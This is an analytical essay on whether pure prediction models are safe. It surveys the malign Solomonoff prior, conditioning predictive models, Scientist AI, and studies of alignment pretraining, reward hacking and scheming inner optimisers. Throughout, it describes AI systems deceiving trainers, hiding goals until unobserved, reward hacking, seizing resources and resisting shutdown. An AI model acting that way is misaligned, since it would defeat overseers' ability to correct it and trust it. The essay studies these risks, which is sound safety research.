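David Matolcsi tries to avoid these difficulties in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that always tries to predict honestly. Neighbouring aliens demand territory, and people ask the oracle whether their president will approve, ten years from now, of having gone to war or of having given in. On any ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased.

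The oracle, however, considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating an oracle at an important moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated cases for each real one. The oracle concludes that the simulators want to influence real oracles that reason in the same way. It estimates that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would show it an unhappy president after a war and a contented one after a surrender. It predicts these outcomes, and people hand over the territory.

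In this version, the simulators can live in a universe like ours, and the oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about them. The argument does not need short programs or an uncomputable prior. Matolcsi offers two diagnoses, one of which is that the oracle and the people have different evidence. A farmer in the surrendered region has good reason to think that his world is real, because nobody trying to influence an oracle would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail, but the oracle cannot rule out that only its own observations exist.

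The other diagnosis is that people asked for the wrong quantity. Suppose there are a million short simulations for every real case. A probability gives every case equal weight, but the decision has lasting consequences only in the real one, where whole planets are at stake. People who care about those consequences want the forecast for the real case, even if it is one in a million. Matolcsi says he takes seriously the possibility that he is in a short simulation, but he would not bet $100 on it, because money would be worthless to him if he won. An oracle that reports plain probabilities cannot weight cases by what is at stake in them.

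The simpler argument has its own weak point, the step from "this may be a simulation" to a particular view of what the simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that a theory on which every possible universe exists predicts everything, and so cannot be used to infer the simulators' values. Wyeth replies that different civilisations' values may still have enough in common to push forecasts in one direction. The oracle in the story relies on shared values of this kind, but nobody has evidence that they exist. Matolcsi himself doubts that the argument will matter in practice, at least for some time.

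Some people would counter the manipulation by refusing to give in to it, because simulators have no reason to run the simulations if users of the prior would never do what they want. Another commenter on Wyeth's post objects that a machine needs beliefs before it can decide anything. The machine would treat a malign hypothesis as an ordinary belief about what will happen next, not as a threat it could defy. A predictor that only applies a formula cannot refuse anyway. Its users could refuse to rely on it for important decisions, but that would make it much less useful.

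### Limited and trained predictors

Real predictors have limited time, and a natural response is to penalise slow programs. Xu discusses the speed prior, which reduces a program's weight according to how long it runs. Programs that simulate billions of years of evolution to produce a civilisation would then get less weight than faster programs that explain the same data. He also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can still contain a slower process. A program might spend time searching for a fast neural network and then use that network for its predictions. The search could contain an agent even though the final network runs quickly.

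One of Wyeth's commenters proposes a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. It keeps a similar limit on total error, measured against the best program within those restrictions. Another commenter points out that our universe takes far too long to simulate, so a time limit would exclude its physics from the hypotheses. The winning program would probably be a cleverer prediction method that the search happened to find, and the error limit would not guarantee that it had no goals of its own. This resembles the problem of inner optimisers in trained models, and it can arise without a civilisation in another universe.

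In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy disputes that the problem comes from the oddities of Solomonoff induction. She thinks three features are enough to cause it: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the machine's own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate which civilisations exist and what they want. Because of the second feature, every hypothesis must include a rule connecting the universe to those observations, and she expects malign hypotheses to need fewer bits for it. In her view, a neural network could be vulnerable, and a reliable defence would probably have to remove the second feature.

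A neural network doesn't hold an explicit list of programs, and a language model does far too little computation per token to simulate a universe. Such a model could be captured only if it reasoned about simulators, as Matolcsi's oracle does, and let its conclusion change its forecasts. Kosoy's third feature therefore determines whether the argument applies to trained models. Efficiency also matters. The first reply to nostalgebraist notes that if a predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power, an agent inside it would have no way to predict better than the other hypotheses.

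### Abstaining when hypotheses disagree

Xu suggests making the choice of universal computer depend on precise historical data, so that manipulators would need a lot of computation to tell which version of the prior people will use. This would fail against a civilisation with enough computing power to reconstruct the history. A more developed remedy is a predictor that abstains when its leading hypotheses disagree. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), for a machine that imitates a person by predicting what they would do next.

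The machine considers every hypothesis whose weight is above a threshold. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it, and otherwise asks the person to choose. Suppose the plain hypothesis gives action A 90% and action B 10%, while a malign one gives them 20% and 80%. The machine takes A 20% of the time, takes B 10% of the time, and asks the person the other 70%. If both hypotheses gave A 90% and B 10%, it would never ask.

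As long as the true hypothesis is among those consulted, the machine is never more likely to choose an action than the person would have been. Unlike the limit on total error, this protects individual decisions, because a malign hypothesis can make the machine ask for help but can't raise the probability of an action above the person's. Cohen and colleagues use this guarantee to limit the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout. They also prove that the machine asks for help less and less often, because each answer counts against the hypotheses that predicted something else.

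The further behind the true hypothesis starts, the lower the threshold must be, and the more hypotheses can make the machine stop and send a query. The chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls below the threshold is at most the threshold divided by its starting weight. If it trails one malign hypothesis by 20 bits, its starting weight is about one in a million, and keeping the chance of losing it to 1% requires a threshold of about one in 100 million. As many as 100 million hypotheses could then be above the threshold, and any of them could trigger a query. If the true hypothesis trails by 100 bits, the same 1% limit requires a threshold of about 10^−32.

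In the discussion of Xu's post, Kosoy raised a problem with having a machine pause when its hypotheses disagree. If it pauses at every small disagreement, it will always be pausing. If it ignores unlikely hypotheses, it may ignore the true one, because Kosoy expects the machine to assign astronomically higher probability to malign hypotheses. Abstention therefore works well only if the true hypothesis is not too much less probable than the malign ones.

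It also requires someone who can supply the right answer. This is easy in imitation, because the person being imitated can act. But when a machine forecasts whether a treaty will last 20 years, nobody yet knows the answer, so if the machine abstains, its users have to decide without a forecast.

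## How the choice of inputs decides what is predicted

Karl hoped to get the theory of safe AI by having a machine predict the Singularity Institute's future papers. Software turns a predictor's probabilities into text by picking the next word at random in proportion to them, adding it to the input and repeating. The resulting text is a sample, one way the input might continue. Suppose the institute has a 5% chance of finding the theory within ten years, and the machine estimates this correctly. If the operators take 20 samples, each covering ten years of papers, about 19 will not contain the theory. The machine has predicted well, but the operators chose an input that made it predict what the institute would publish, when they wanted a solution to the institute's problem.

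The commenter who warned that a machine able to predict a whole journal issue could argue for its own release was describing what the machine is able to do. Whether it prints such an argument depends on the input. If the input is 50 papers on decision theory, the most likely continuation is another paper on decision theory, and a plea for release would be a poor prediction. The plea becomes the natural continuation when the input is the opening pages of a story in which a captive AI addresses its guard. A capable predictor would then print a good plea without having any wish to leave, and this could have the same effect on the reader as a plea from a machine that did want to leave.

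Karl's operators might come close to such an input by accident. After 19 disappointing samples, they would be tempted to add a line stating that the institute has found the theory, and the machine would then predict what kind of text follows a line like that.

### Specifying what a text shows

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that developers have built a pure predictor and examines what could still go wrong when people use it for very hard tasks. "Conditioning" means giving the predictor an input and having it predict what would follow if that input were real.

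They compare a language model's training data to camera footage. The model predicts what the collected text would show, and the user can specify only what the text shows, not what is true. If the input describes camera footage of a diamond in a vault, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a document titled "A full solution" may not contain one.

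Hubinger and colleagues tried this with a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model produced text announcing a full solution and outlining the report's contents, because the new heading made a confident claim more likely. Hubinger and colleagues say they could not tell whether this text was also the model's best attempt at a solution.

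Dates cause a similar problem. Karl needed papers from the future, but a model trained on past text may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. If it does, Karl would get a present-day writer's idea of the institute's later work. Another version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same articles with an earlier date. It was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that the model learns to rely on the labels. Users could then specify a future date, though the model might still detect that the label is false.

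### Who would have written this?

To continue a text well, a predictor has to estimate who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional human players, but by 2022, a game above a certain strength was almost certainly played by a computer. If AI systems come to write better research papers than people do, a paper above a certain quality will almost certainly have been written by an AI.

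Asking a predictor for better text can shift its prediction from human authors to AI authors. Suppose it estimates that AIs write 30% of research papers, and that a paper by an AI is 50 times as likely as one by a person to have the quality the user specifies. The odds of an AI author are 30 to 70 before the predictor takes quality into account and 1,500 to 70 afterwards, a probability of about 96%. If a paper by an AI were only five times as likely to have that quality, the probability would be 68%.

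This would do no harm if all AI authors were trustworthy. But if one in ten were hostile, nearly 10% of the samples in this example would be predictions of what a hostile AI would write, compared with 3% without the request for quality. Hubinger and colleagues worry about inputs that specify a complete solution to alignment within a year. Because people are very unlikely to find one so soon, the predictor might assign the highest probability to the text coming from a deceptive AI that published a false solution to manipulate its readers.

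The predictor doesn't have to be hostile or superintelligent for this to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Taking the researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher is human and means no harm. The training data doesn't have to contain text by such an AI, because the predictor only has to have learned that one could exist. A weak predictor would imitate one poorly, so the danger grows as the predictor improves, even though its task stays the same.

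Some early evidence suggests that models make this kind of guess. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the heading "The future of AI", it wrote a bland article and attributed it to "an AI writer" in the last line. When they asked for the author before the article began, it gave the name Sophia. They suggest that the model may have inferred the author from its own output. However, OpenAI had also trained this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

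The method also becomes riskier as people need it more. The more likely hostile AIs are to appear, the more people need the predicted solution, and the more likely it is to come from one of those AIs. Predicting a future full of AI authors is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely, but the solution is then less needed.

### Describing a world with fewer AIs

Hubinger and colleagues recommend having the predictor continue text that humans would write, and they consider several ways to make a human author more likely. For example, a user could write an input that describes a world where AI progress has stalled. It might include news reports of a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, or of a nuclear war that set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for decades. The predictor would then predict what those researchers wrote.

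This has a limit, because a superintelligent AI that already existed in secret could fake news reports. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the existence of a hostile AI that would fake exactly what the input shows. If the input describes an event that had a 1 in 100 chance of really happening, the chance that the hostile AI is behind it is about 9%. If the event had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the figure is about 91%. An input meant to exclude AIs can therefore make one more likely. Users might not expect this, since the result depends on the predictor's estimates. For instance, the predictor might model international politics well enough to assign a nuclear war a far lower probability than its users do.

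Training only on text from before powerful AI was plausible would lower the starting probability of a hidden AI. But it would waste recent data and limit the predictor to work that people could plausibly have done by then. If developers keep the recent data and the input describes a nuclear war in 2020, the input contradicts the training data, and the predictor may treat it as fiction or as a record that somebody has tampered with.

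The user can also accept that an AI may have written the predicted text, but make a trustworthy AI more likely by stating in the input that all the major companies have adopted a safer way to build AI. One objection is that the user must then know of a safer way that works, and could simply use it. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the user can also describe a world with more cooperation and testing than the real one, but they would use this approach mainly as a backup, in case an input meant to exclude AI authors fails.

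### Smaller requests and safer outputs

Users could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, so that they don't have to trust the author. But people don't know how to state most useful questions in that form, and the checking program may have flaws that a clever author could exploit. The risk increases if a person reads the output.

Users could make a smaller request and ask the predictor how to write safe inputs. Human researchers are more likely to solve that problem than all of alignment, so a good answer is more plausibly the work of a human. The users would still need a safe way to ask, and the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists.

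Users may also be able to divide the work into parts. Each input would call for a prediction of what one team achieves in a short period, and the users would generate the samples in parallel. They could not feed one sample into the next run, because a year of research that appears overnight is less plausible as human work than research that took a year. More samples can also raise the risk that at least one is what a hostile AI would write. If that risk is 1% per sample and independent between samples, it is about 63% for 100 samples. Extra samples add no risk if the predictor gives hostile authorship a probability of either 0 or 1 and only the users are unsure which, since the samples are then all safe or all unsafe.

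The last proposal is that users make increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the outputs stop improving, because asking for more than the predictor can deliver makes it more likely to imitate an AI author without improving the output. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful inputs might extend this method from the work of an average person to anything a group of humans could conceivably produce. Beyond that, they expect a request for better work to practically guarantee that the predictor imitates an AI. The method is therefore limited, but it depends less than the disaster scenarios do on guesses about how the predictor models hidden AIs.

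Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the predictor learns never to predict any. If the filter misses some, the predictor learns that AI text can get through. A hostile AI could also persuade a person to write text for it, so human-written text would not necessarily be safe.

### Recording who said what

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping such text but changing how the training data records it. The data would train Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability that statements are true. Ordinary training data contains the sentence "X", and a language model learns to produce sentences like it. In Scientist AI's training data, the sentence becomes "source S claimed X", with details such as the date and place of publication. The paper calls this conversion epistemic contextualization.

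Each record is one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is a "communication act", which records only that somebody said something. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a 2025 Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The statement is false, but the record that the society made it is true. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is a fact that a certain person said it.

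The same conversion applies to goals. Suppose the data contains a conversation in which a chatbot says it will resist being switched off. A base model trained on the conversation learns to continue it, and may produce similar threats when given a similar input. Scientist AI would receive the fact that a certain chatbot produced the sentence on a certain date, and would have to explain why, for example because the chatbot had that aim or because it was copying a novel. Scientist AI would therefore use the threat as evidence about the chatbot, and would not be trained to make threats itself.

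This still leaves the problem of how the system learns what is true, since most of its records show only what people said. Bengio and colleagues require it to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a source claims X, alongside others such as error or deceit. Suppose that 1,000 web pages say a herb cures malaria, but records of a trial show that patients who took it recovered no faster. A language model completing a sentence about the herb may well repeat the claim. Scientist AI should find that the pages copied one another, because that explains both the pages and the trial. Users would ask it whether the herb works, and could ask separately what a website would say about it.

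This could help with the problem of AI authors. A user who wants to know whether a method of building AI is safe would ask for the probability that the method causes a certain harm. That question does not depend on who might write about the method, so the user would not need a paper by a trustworthy author. Somebody still has to think of the method and describe it precisely, so this kind of predictor offers less than Karl's idea of reading off a finished theory.

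Bengio and colleagues set out what the conversion must achieve but provide no completed algorithm. Deciding which records count as facts may be difficult. A table of results in a medical journal, for example, could count as measurements or as the researchers' claim that they took them. If it counts as measurements and the researchers invented them, the system will treat false data as true. Bengio and colleagues accept that rare errors may occur. They propose to classify most sources as communication acts, check data quality, and have the system abstain more often when it is uncertain. They also would not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to repeat the expensive early training.

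They reply to several objections, including that the method must take sides on whether moral claims can be true. They answer that everyone can agree on whether a person said "torture is wrong", whatever their own views on torture or truth. They promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false, and do not claim that the system will discover moral truths.

Another objection is that direct facts are rare outside mathematics and science, so the system may not learn to judge truth in other fields. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system gets practice in every field, because it must consider whether each reported claim is true. They also expect the structure of language to help it apply the distinction between facts and claims to new subjects. They describe these as assumptions that need testing.

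The objection closest to the diamond example is that a system's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. In the design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, the system can reason through statements in ordinary language. The probabilities it estimates for those statements determine its answer, and training penalises it if they are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues concede that the system might still have some knowledge that it cannot put into words. They argue separately that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, and that argument does not require a full solution to this problem.

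### Does text about AI change how models behave?

Contextualization is needed because models trained on depictions of misaligned AIs can start to behave like them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, and text about menacing non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two more, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

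The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Since these were base models, their answers were predictions of what an AI assistant would do. Some questions each had nearly 3,000 artificial documents covering the same scenario. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

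| Training text | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The questions without matching documents are the better test, because the model had not been trained on thousands of stories about the same situations. On those questions, adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, but adding documents about badly behaved ones had none. The evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes models worse comes mainly from the model trained on very little of it. Tice and colleagues note that this model had probably also not learned the reasons for and against harmful actions in such situations. A commenter on the *Alignment Pretraining* forum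 post guessed that removing the discussion would make models more aligned at first but could also cause misalignment less directly.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. According to the abstract in the *Alignment Pretraining* forum post, further training on harmless data moved models back towards their earlier rates.

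The study has clear limits. The researchers trained each model only once, because training is expensive. Models of this size cannot carry out the complex plans that the questions describe, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting on one.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, examines what models do when given a task. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request. The researchers wrote documents about a fictional version of Anthropic's Claude model that often did this, and others about a version that never did. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after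 training on those about an honest one. The rate rose even though the prompts contained only examples of good behaviour. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

The documents about an honest Claude also had a side effect on the largest model. It showed signs of reasoning about how to get reward in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%, apparently because some of the documents said that following the user's intent was the best way to earn reward. Realistic further training removed almost all of the worst effects and greatly weakened the others. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

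Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training overrides such documents. They built a new task, rather than repeating the study by Tice and colleagues, in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading voyage. They first trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers that follow a charter of rules, even at the expense of profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so an interview would not have revealed the difference.

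The model also followed rules less reliably when it had only read about them. Its examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, and it followed those five almost perfectly. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them.

These experiments suggest that, for chat assistants, a few direct examples can outweigh a lot of description. A pure predictor receives no further training of that kind. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst models was widest before the further training, when they were still base models. The choice of training text therefore matters most for the kind of machine Karl had in mind, at least when someone asks it to predict what an AI would do.

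### Which inputs favour the claim

The argument that a pure sequence predictor is safe is strongest when the sequence has no author. A model that reads only rainfall records avoids the problems of this section because the records contain no one's intentions for it to imitate. Old texts by known people are the next best input, particularly if the user asks for something those people could easily have written. The predictor may still imitate a dishonest person, but readers have long experience of judging human writers.

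The claim becomes less plausible as the source of the text becomes harder to identify. Anonymous web pages, text that may come from other AIs, and the predictor's own earlier outputs all make an AI author more likely. Accurate records of who said what would help, and so would asking questions about facts instead of requesting documents. Karl's input was a collection of papers by known people, which is fairly safe as long as the operators want more papers of the same kind. But they wanted a theory that nobody had been able to write, and the more strongly an input indicates that such a theory will follow, the less likely the predicted author is to be one of the institute's researchers.

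## Whether training for prediction yields a system that only predicts

Careful inputs help only if the system actually predicts what would follow them. Nobody can tell whether it does by reading the training code, because the code contains only a rule for adjusting parameters to improve forecasts. Nobody writes the procedure by which a language model arrives at its probabilities. A system trained only to predict could therefore still pursue something else, in which case the first premise of the case for the innocuous box would be false.

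### How training could produce an inner optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the terms that researchers now use for this problem. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it, not by the cap.

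Training is an optimiser, since it searches for parameters that lower the loss. If the resulting model also runs a search, it is what Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. Programmers choose the training objective, but they do not write the inner optimiser's objective, which only has to produce good scores on the training data. Salib's example of an AI that hoarded keys after training had rewarded it for opening chests shows how the two objectives can differ. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system's skills may carry over to new settings even when the intended objective does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong objective.

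A particular concern of the paper is "deceptive alignment", in which a model understands the training objective and meets it only because doing so serves another aim. Such a model would score as well as an honest one for as long as scoring well served that aim.

Any practical predictor has to search for the best use of its limited computing time. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues accept that this makes a competent predictor an inner optimiser in a limited sense. They worry that it might come to treat the rest of the world, and not only its own computation, as a resource for making predictions. They think it would be very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether a system draws the boundary between the two in the right place.

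### The 2022 debate

In April 2022, people debated online whether a predictor would cross that boundary. The opening post argued that a strong predictor tends to become a "consequentialist", meaning a system that pursues its objective by any route that works.

The author accepted that offline training rules out some ways a predictor could come to do more than predict. If developers scored a model on how well it predicted a live camera feed, the best strategy would be to seize the camera and make it show a blank picture forever. A model that learns from a fixed dataset gains nothing from doing this, and if nobody acts on its outputs during training, it gets no practice at manipulating people either. But the author argued that a strong predictor makes thousands of small decisions every second about which parts of its input matter and which calculations to run first. Training has shaped both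 these decisions and the predictor's general reasoning ability to serve accuracy. If the system later became able to break into other computers and run its calculations on them, the author expected it to use this ability to improve its accuracy, as it had used its earlier ones. The author presented this as a default assumption and granted that a general predictor does not logically have to be a consequentialist.

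A commenter objected that gradient descent would remove any tendency to distort current forecasts to make later ones easier. Distorted forecasts are less accurate, so they raise the loss, and training weakens whatever part of the model produced them. Offline training provides no later gain to outweigh this penalty.

The author replied that the penalty applies only to a model that distorts its forecasts during training. A consequentialist model that is too weak to do anything else predicts well. By the time it is capable of more, it also understands its situation, and it keeps predicting well until it can act without being corrected. Its training record is then the same as a harmless model's.

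The commenter thought the same argument would apply to models that nobody expects training to produce. One model might predict well in training and then only crash with an error message, and another might then show only a picture of a paper clip. Both would have perfect training records, so such a record is no reason to expect the schemer. The commenter also doubted that training could reach the schemer by small steps. Before any model could reliably tell training from deployment, an earlier one would sometimes get it wrong, distort a forecast during training and be penalized. Further training could make the model better at hiding, but the commenter thought it much easier for training to remove the planning altogether.

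This last argument depends on how often a scheming process mistakes training for deployment. As a rough calculation, suppose the true probability of a token is 50% and the process shifts the forecast to 60%. The expected log loss rises by about 0.03 bits. If the process makes the mistake half the time, the average increase is about 0.015 bits per forecast, which is a clear training signal. If it makes the mistake once in 1,000 forecasts, the average increase is only about 0.00003 bits, and training might take a very long time to remove the process. The commenter's case is therefore strongest against clumsy early schemers and weakest against a competent one that appears suddenly. Neither side had a way to estimate how likely a sudden appearance is. The author admitted to being far less certain than a theorem would justify, and did not know whether training would favour the harmless model or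 the schemer when both fit the data.

### Which kind of model is simpler

The comparison with a crashing model leaves out the fact that such a model needs two unrelated rules, one for predicting in training and one for crashing afterwards. A schemer needs only one aim, because predicting well in training protects its chance to act on that aim later. If training favours simple models, as many researchers believe, the schemer has an advantage over the crashing model. But the important comparison is between the schemer and an honest predictor.

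In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction does unusually well in this comparison. All the candidates need extensive knowledge of the world to score well, so they differ in length only in the description of their aims. An aim such as satisfying human preferences takes a long description, even for a system that knows the world well. A schemer can have a short aim and work out while running what its trainers want to see. But predicting the next token is also a short aim, so a schemer's aim would be little or no shorter.

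Suppose, for illustration, that human preferences take 5,000 bits to describe, a simple long-term aim takes 50 and next-token prediction takes 60. Deception would save 4,950 bits in a system trained to satisfy preferences, but only 10 in a predictor.

One complication is that a predictor also has to represent where its data comes from. "Whatever appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022" is a clear enough rule for ordinary cases, but the model needs some way to extend it to cases the rule does not cover, such as a future in which nobody collects web pages. This lengthens the description and could make training more likely to produce a schemer. The shortest solution might be to consider every possible source of the data, but that would include the simulators in Christiano's argument. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting the data as simply as possible, so that the honest description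 stays short.

They give two more reasons why a predictor may be less likely to scheme. A schemer has to know that it is a model in training, and this knowledge barely helps a model predict ordinary text. A schemer also has to care about the future, but the loss for each token measures only how well the model predicted that token. Both advantages may shrink as models improve. Knowledge about itself would eventually help a model predict text about AI companies, or text that it had written. People make long-term plans, so a model that predicts people well must contain machinery for working out such plans. Gradient descent might then adapt that machinery for the model's own use. They think this is especially likely if developers add reinforcement learning.

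Having a predictor describe imaginary worlds would also help a scheming model, since nobody can check what researchers would have written in a world that never existed. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that prediction is the easiest aim they know of to instil in a model. They would still want tools for inspecting a model's internal workings to confirm that it has this aim.

### A score for every token

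The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* similarly argues that predictive training leaves little room for distant goals to develop, because a predictor gets so much feedback. (A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) A chess program that learns only from wins and losses may get one score for a game of 80 moves, and very different ways of playing can earn that score, whereas a predictor that reads 80 tokens gets 80 scores. If the predictor had an aim beyond the current token, that aim could affect the world only by changing some of its forecasts, which would make them less accurate than the best ones available.

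The essay distinguishes instrumental behaviour at the level of the trajectory, meaning the sequence of outputs, from instrumental behaviour at the level of the model, which looks similar from outside. When a model continues a story about a bank robber, the actions in the text are aimed at robbing a bank because that is the robber's goal. This is trajectory-level behaviour. Model-level behaviour would mean that the model itself distorted its forecasts to bring something about, whatever the text was about. Useful predictors need the trajectory-level kind, because predicting people well requires being able to continue their plans. Only the model-level kind would show that training had failed to produce a predictor.

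The essay accepts that predictors will develop internal search, but it considers a hostile inner optimiser very unlikely. One that developed gradually would have to reveal itself in its forecasts before it was able to hide. One that appeared suddenly would need, from the start, a coherent aim and the skill to protect that aim from further training. The essay also suggests that predictive training could remove deception. If a deceptive agent behaves well whenever it is watched, developers could train a new predictor on records of that good behaviour. The records would contain no evidence of how the agent would act unobserved, so the new predictor would probably not reproduce that hidden behaviour.

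The argument from dense feedback does not cover cases where several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank example. In those cases, no score prevents a model from choosing between the forecasts by some other standard. The essay lists this as an open problem, along with whether two training runs that differ only in their random starting values could produce one model with goals and one without. It offers no proof that goals cannot arise, and its author had not finished the experiments it proposes.

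### What next-token training rewards

A language model's output becomes part of its input as it generates text, so it could make its later predictions easier by steering towards simple text. Ordinary training on fixed text does not reward this.

Suppose half the texts that begin a certain way continue with word A and half with word B. After A, eight next words are equally likely, so the best possible loss on the next word is 3 bits. After B, the next word is certain and the loss is zero. A model that matches these frequencies gives A and B 50% each, for an average loss of 1 bit on the first word and 1.5 on the second. If the model instead steers toward the more predictable continuation by giving B 90%, its loss on the first word rises to about 1.74 bits. Its loss on the second stays at 1.5 because half the texts still continue with A, so steering increases the total loss.

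The result would be different if developers let the model write its own text and scored it on how well it predicted what it had written. A model that chose B 90% of the time would have a total loss of about 0.77 bits, compared with 2.5 bits for the honest model. Developers don't calculate this score when they train a model on a fixed collection of text.

Training does reward a different kind of looking ahead. A transformer, the usual design for language models, stores intermediate results at each token and can use them to predict later tokens. Training reduces the sum of the losses at all positions, so when it adjusts the calculation at position 10, it takes into account the effect on the losses at positions 10, 11, 12 and so on. The model may therefore learn to calculate things at position 10 that are useful only for later predictions.

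Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether models compute results to help predict later tokens rather than the current one. They call this "pre-caching" and contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where results that help with the current token also help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained some models normally and others with "myopic" training, which doesn't adjust the computation at each position for its effect on later positions.

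They first built an artificial task in which the model sometimes had to output a sum of ten terms, each calculated from one of the previous ten numbers. The model could easily calculate each term as its number arrived, but it was too small to easily calculate all ten at the end. In one version, normal training reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached only 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The normally trained models had learned to calculate the terms in advance, even in versions where most of the terms were never needed.

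The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without pre-caching. Across models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so the results cannot show how much today's models pre-cache.

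*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal state reveals about the tokens it will produce later. On one kind of task, the state mainly contained information about the next few tokens. But when the task was easier to solve by working backwards from the end, the state contained a good deal about distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on the task.

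Neither study found models choosing tokens to make their later predictions easier. Pre-caching is like remembering a clue in a detective novel, which prepares the reader for a later chapter but isn't an attempt to influence how it ends. Still, pre-caching means that "it only predicts the next token" is a poor description of what happens inside a model. The model may represent where a text is going well before it gets there, an ability that a schemer would also need.

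### Base models that act

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is a direct test of how base models behave when they can take actions. The researchers gave six base models tasks that normally go to AI agents, such as repairing faults in real software. Because the models had not been further trained as assistants, the researchers presented each task as a document to continue, in the form of a log of someone working on the problem. The log opened with a few steps from another model's attempt that did not give away the solution. Whenever the base model wrote a command, a program ran it and added the result to the log. If the model tried to finish without changing anything, or kept repeating itself, it received one short hint.

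On the software repairs, the success rate for a single attempt ranged from 7% to 38% with one set of tools and from 4% to 39% with another. The best models succeeded on 27% of a set of command-line tasks and 29% of a set of research questions. Qin and colleagues also tracked one of their own models during training. Its success rate on the repairs rose from 10% to 27% during the stage when they first added records resembling agents' work to the training text. They also lengthened the training passages at that stage, so the new text may not account for the whole increase.

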